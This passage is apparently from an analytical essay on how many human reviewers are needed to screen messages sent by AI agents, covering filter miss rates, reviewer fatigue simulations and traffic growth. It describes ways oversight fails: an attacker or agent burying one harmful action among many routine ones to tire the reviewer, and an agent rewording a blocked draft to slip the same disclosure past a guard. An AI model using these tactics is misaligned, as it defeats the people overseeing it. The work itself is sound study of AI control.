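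The third organisation cannot make a similar trade-off. It has 100 times the second's traffic and the same filter, so it needs 100 times the staff. To manage with eight people, it would have to review only 0.004% of messages, or one in 25,000.

No filter could do that if one message in a thousand is bad. The organisation would then send 10,000 bad messages a day, and a filter with a 17% miss rate would flag 8,300 of them. Even with no false alarms, the organisation would need 166 people just to confirm the correct ones. With false alarms included, it would need about 970 people instead of 800, and the second organisation would need ten instead of eight. Better filters can remove false alarms, but the number of correct alarms still grows with the traffic.

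At least one company already operates at the scale of the third case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI developers have published about monitoring their internal agents. At Anthropic, software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or 7 to 14 million a day. People read about 50 of them a week.

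At 50 careful reviews a day, reading every flagged transcript would take 400 people working five days a week. The number that people actually read would take one person a single day. The comparison with message review is loose, because a transcript records a whole session and takes longer to read than a message. Software also filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before anyone sees them, and none is held for approval. But it suggests that an organisation with millions of records a day, and no rule that a person must approve each flagged one, doesn't hire 400 readers.

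Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags in one week and people could still read only about 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough. A release gate would face the same surge if an attacker took over one of the purchasing agents.

### How long each margin lasts

A margin of safety is easier to judge in doublings of traffic. Hiring a second team of ten provides capacity for one doubling. A filter that cuts the share of messages needing review from 100% to 0.4% lets the original team cover 250 times as much traffic, or about eight doublings.

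The table uses two growth rates because the doubling time is uncertain. The faster rate is 41.5% a quarter, which DataDome recorded for AI agents' visits to websites. At that rate, traffic doubles about every six months. The slower rate is 30% a year, which Naito uses as an example.

| Change | Traffic covered | Doublings | Lasts at 41.5% a quarter | Lasts at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviewers | 2 times | 1.0 | 6 months | 2.6 years |
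| 144 reviews each instead of 50 | 2.9 times | 1.5 | 9 months | 4 years |
| One complete order instead of five messages | 5 times | 2.3 | 14 months | 6 years |
| Filter with *f* = 8.5% | 12 times | 3.6 | 21 months | 9 years |
| Filter with *f* = 0.4% | 250 times | 8.0 | 4 years | 21 years |

The gain in the second row comes from giving up careful reading, so it is not a real one. The filters' gains are real but happen only once. Going from 1,000 messages a day to 100,000 uses up 6.6 of the eight doublings in traffic that the better filter allows, which is why the second organisation can manage with fewer people than the first. Growing from 100,000 to 10 million would take another 6.6, and only 1.3 are left.

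A team can also start with little spare capacity. Ten reviewers who check 0.4% of 100,000 daily messages could maintain that share until traffic reached 125,000 messages a day. At the faster growth rate, that would take about two months, which may be less time than it takes to hire and train another reviewer.

Naito proves that if the work of reviewing grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity. Extra staff and one-off cuts in the work delay that date, but each further delay is harder to achieve than the last. At 30% growth, even a permanent 95% cut delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left, and if growth stops, the work never exceeds capacity.

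Naito's proposal is meant for institutions, such as patent offices, that can't control how much outsiders send them. He would limit how many submissions each verified person can make, and require a longer wait for unusually long or complicated ones. A manufacturer's outgoing messages come from its own agents, so it can cap them directly, for example by allowing a fixed number per order. The purchasing department would object, since the manufacturer presumably bought the agents for their speed.

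### How much the team then stops

Reviewers have a chance to catch bad messages if traffic stays under both ceilings, but whether they do depends on their detection rate, *d*. The table applies the earlier formula, (1 − miss rate) × *d*, to a gate where reviewers can release anything the filter flags. It uses two miss rates because the filter missed 17% of real cases of overreach and 5.7% of generated examples of data theft.

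| Detection rate, *d* | Stopped at a 17% miss rate | Stopped at a 5.7% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 17% | 14% | 16% |
| 60% | 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 83% | 94% |

Suppose 100 of the second organisation's 100,000 messages are bad. Very good reviewers, with a detection rate of 90%, stop about 75 of them. Reviewers who do no better than the testers at the start of a session stop 14. The filter and the wage bill are the same in both cases, and every release has a person's name beside it.

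The last row of the table implies that adding reviewers can increase leaks. The filter flags 83 of the 100 bad messages and would stop all 83 if it blocked them automatically, so reviewers with the power to release messages can only lower that number. Their contribution is to release about 400 harmless messages that the filter flagged by mistake. That may well justify the review, since some of those messages are orders the factory needs. But reviewers with a detection rate of 17% also release 69 bad messages a day.

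The guard could return a blocked draft to the agent with a reason, as Codex does. The purchasing agent might then remove the sentence about 14 March and send the rest. A person would see only the drafts that the agent couldn't repair. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. The guard would still need a limit on rejected drafts, because an agent could use the reason to disguise the same disclosure.

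The formula also shows when an organisation can't reach its target. If it needs to stop 80% of bad messages and the filter misses 17%, its reviewers must catch 96% of the bad messages they see. If the filter misses more than 20%, the organisation can't reach the target however many reviewers it hires. Recent miss rates are somewhat lower. The filter in auto mode missed between 7% and 11% in later tests, and the reviewer in Codex missed 9.7% of generated cases of overreach. Combined with human reviewers who catch 90%, filters with those miss rates would stop between 80% and 84% of bad messages.

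The detection rate in the formula has to be the rate for flagged messages, which may differ from the rate for all messages. In the swapped-command study, testers refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands and 14.6% of those the classifier blocked. That gap is small, but the testers didn't know what the classifier had decided.

Reviewers who see only flagged messages could do much better. Bad messages make up a much larger share of the two-stage queue, so people may be less likely to miss them. The reviewers would also know that software had found something suspicious, and at 50 messages a day they would have time to look for it.

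The detection rate may not reach 90%, for two reasons. The harmless messages left in the queue are the ones that a careful model mistook for harmful ones, so a person may also find the two hard to tell apart. Five in six flags are still false alarms, and a reviewer may learn to expect them. Nobody appears to have measured detection in a queue of this kind, so 90% is a target rather than a forecast.

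### A simulated reviewer who tires

If attention is limited, sending more messages to a reviewer could make a gate less safe. Turan tests this in a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026). He listed 125 possible actions by a coding agent and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He deliberately included many hard cases, such as disguised commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Simple rules or a language model gave each action a risk score. Every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

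The reviewer follows a formula for fatigue:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th review, and it stays there.

By changing the score at which actions went to the reviewer, Turan found the review share that let the least danger through.

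| Reviewer's capacity | Best review share | Danger that passes at the best share | Danger that passes if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing all actions was worse than reviewing about two thirds of them, because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. But if she reviews too few, dangerous actions go ahead without her review.

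Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption. Turan did not fit it to measurements of people, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Much of the result follows from the formula alone. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 goes through 125 evenly mixed actions, her average reliability is 48%, so about 52% of the danger gets through. Turan also acknowledges that the model makes a fresh reviewer too reliable, since real people make mistakes from the start. After 50 prompts, the simulated reviewer would still catch about half of the dangerous actions, while the testers in Anthropic's study caught about 5%.

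The best review shares are also well past the reviewer's capacity. Two thirds of the actions is about 80 reviews, more than three times what a reviewer with a capacity of 25 can do perfectly. This happens because the scoring model was weak on such hard cases. It could avoid missing any danger only by sending nearly every safe action to the reviewer too, and a tired reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer. Review therefore doesn't suddenly become useless at the attention ceiling, and with a poor filter it can make sense to go beyond it.

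Turan's second simulation is closer to the problem of agents that send many messages. An attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer, whose capacity is again 25. If 88% of the harmless actions go to her, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If only 26% go to her, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. A purchasing agent could have the same effect without an attacker, by asking a supplier 50 routine questions before it mentions the assembly line.

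It is also hard to define a bad message. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. These reviewers were also simulated, but real ones could easily disagree as much over a bargaining position. An organisation has to decide which messages its reviewers should stop before it can make much use of a detection rate.

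### Which input moves the answer most

Ten reviewers can cover 125,000 messages a day at a review share of 0.4%. The next table changes one input at a time from this baseline.

| Input | Range | Messages a day that the team can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Review share | 8.5% to 0.4% | 5,900 to 125,000 |
| Careful reviews per person per day | 25 to 100 | 62,500 to 250,000 |
| Number of reviewers | 5 to 20 | 62,500 to 250,000 |
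| Share of messages that are bad | 1% to almost none | 41,000 to 125,000 |
| Minutes per review | 5 to 1 | 125,000 throughout |
| Utilisation | 50% to 95% | 125,000 throughout |
| Hours per reviewer | 3 to 8 | 125,000 throughout |

The three time inputs don't change the estimate within these ranges, because reviewers run out of attention before they run out of time. Time becomes the limit only if a review takes longer than about 5.8 minutes. Faster software for displaying and approving messages would therefore help this team little, unless it also made the messages easier to judge.

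The review share has by far the largest effect on how much traffic the team can cover, and it can vary a lot between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Changing models could therefore increase a manufacturer's review queue by about a third, even if accuracy barely changed.

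Adding the filter's second stage lowers the share of messages that people review, so reviewers can cover 21 times as much traffic. It also lets more bad messages through unread, which the table does not show. An organisation therefore has to choose the filter's settings and the number of reviewers together, starting from the share of bad messages that it needs to stop.

The detection rate, *d*, affects that share most. Raising *d* from 5% to 90% raises the share stopped from 4% to 75%. Raising the miss rate from 9% to 30%, the full width of its confidence interval, lowers the share stopped by very good reviewers from 82% to 63%.

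The largest uncertainty in the estimate is how a reviewer's detection rate varies with her workload. Suppose the organisation wants to stop half of its bad messages. If 17% of them never reach a reviewer, reviewers must catch 60% of the rest. On Turan's curve with a capacity of 50, a reviewer can do about 140 reviews a day before her average falls below 60%, which is almost as many as she has time for. With a capacity of 25, she can do about 90. If she performs like the testers in Anthropic's study, she never reaches 60%, so her review isn't meaningful at any level of traffic.

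An organisation can measure its own curve. Naito suggests plotting each day's workload against the errors discovered later, and keeping workload below the point where errors start to rise. Few leaks are discovered, so a release team would need seeded tests. Ten reviewers could work at four daily quotas, such as 25, 50, 100 and 140, and each receive two seeded messages a day. In four weeks that would give 100 results for each quota, enough to tell a detection rate of 75% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence.

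Asking reviewers how many messages they can handle would be much less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing faults with no outward sign.

Once the organisation knows its limit, it needs a rule for when traffic exceeds it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The framework gives no figure for the maximum. It also recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If the time per message falls while the approval rate stays the same,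 the team has probably passed its limit.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents while they run, ties the time allowed for a human response to how long an action remains reversible. A message to another company is irreversible once the recipient has read it, so the guard has to decide before the message is sent. If no reviewer is free, the draft should stay inside the company. Late orders will then show the manufacturer that review has reached its limit. People notice and complain about late orders, but not about a message that a tired reviewer approved.
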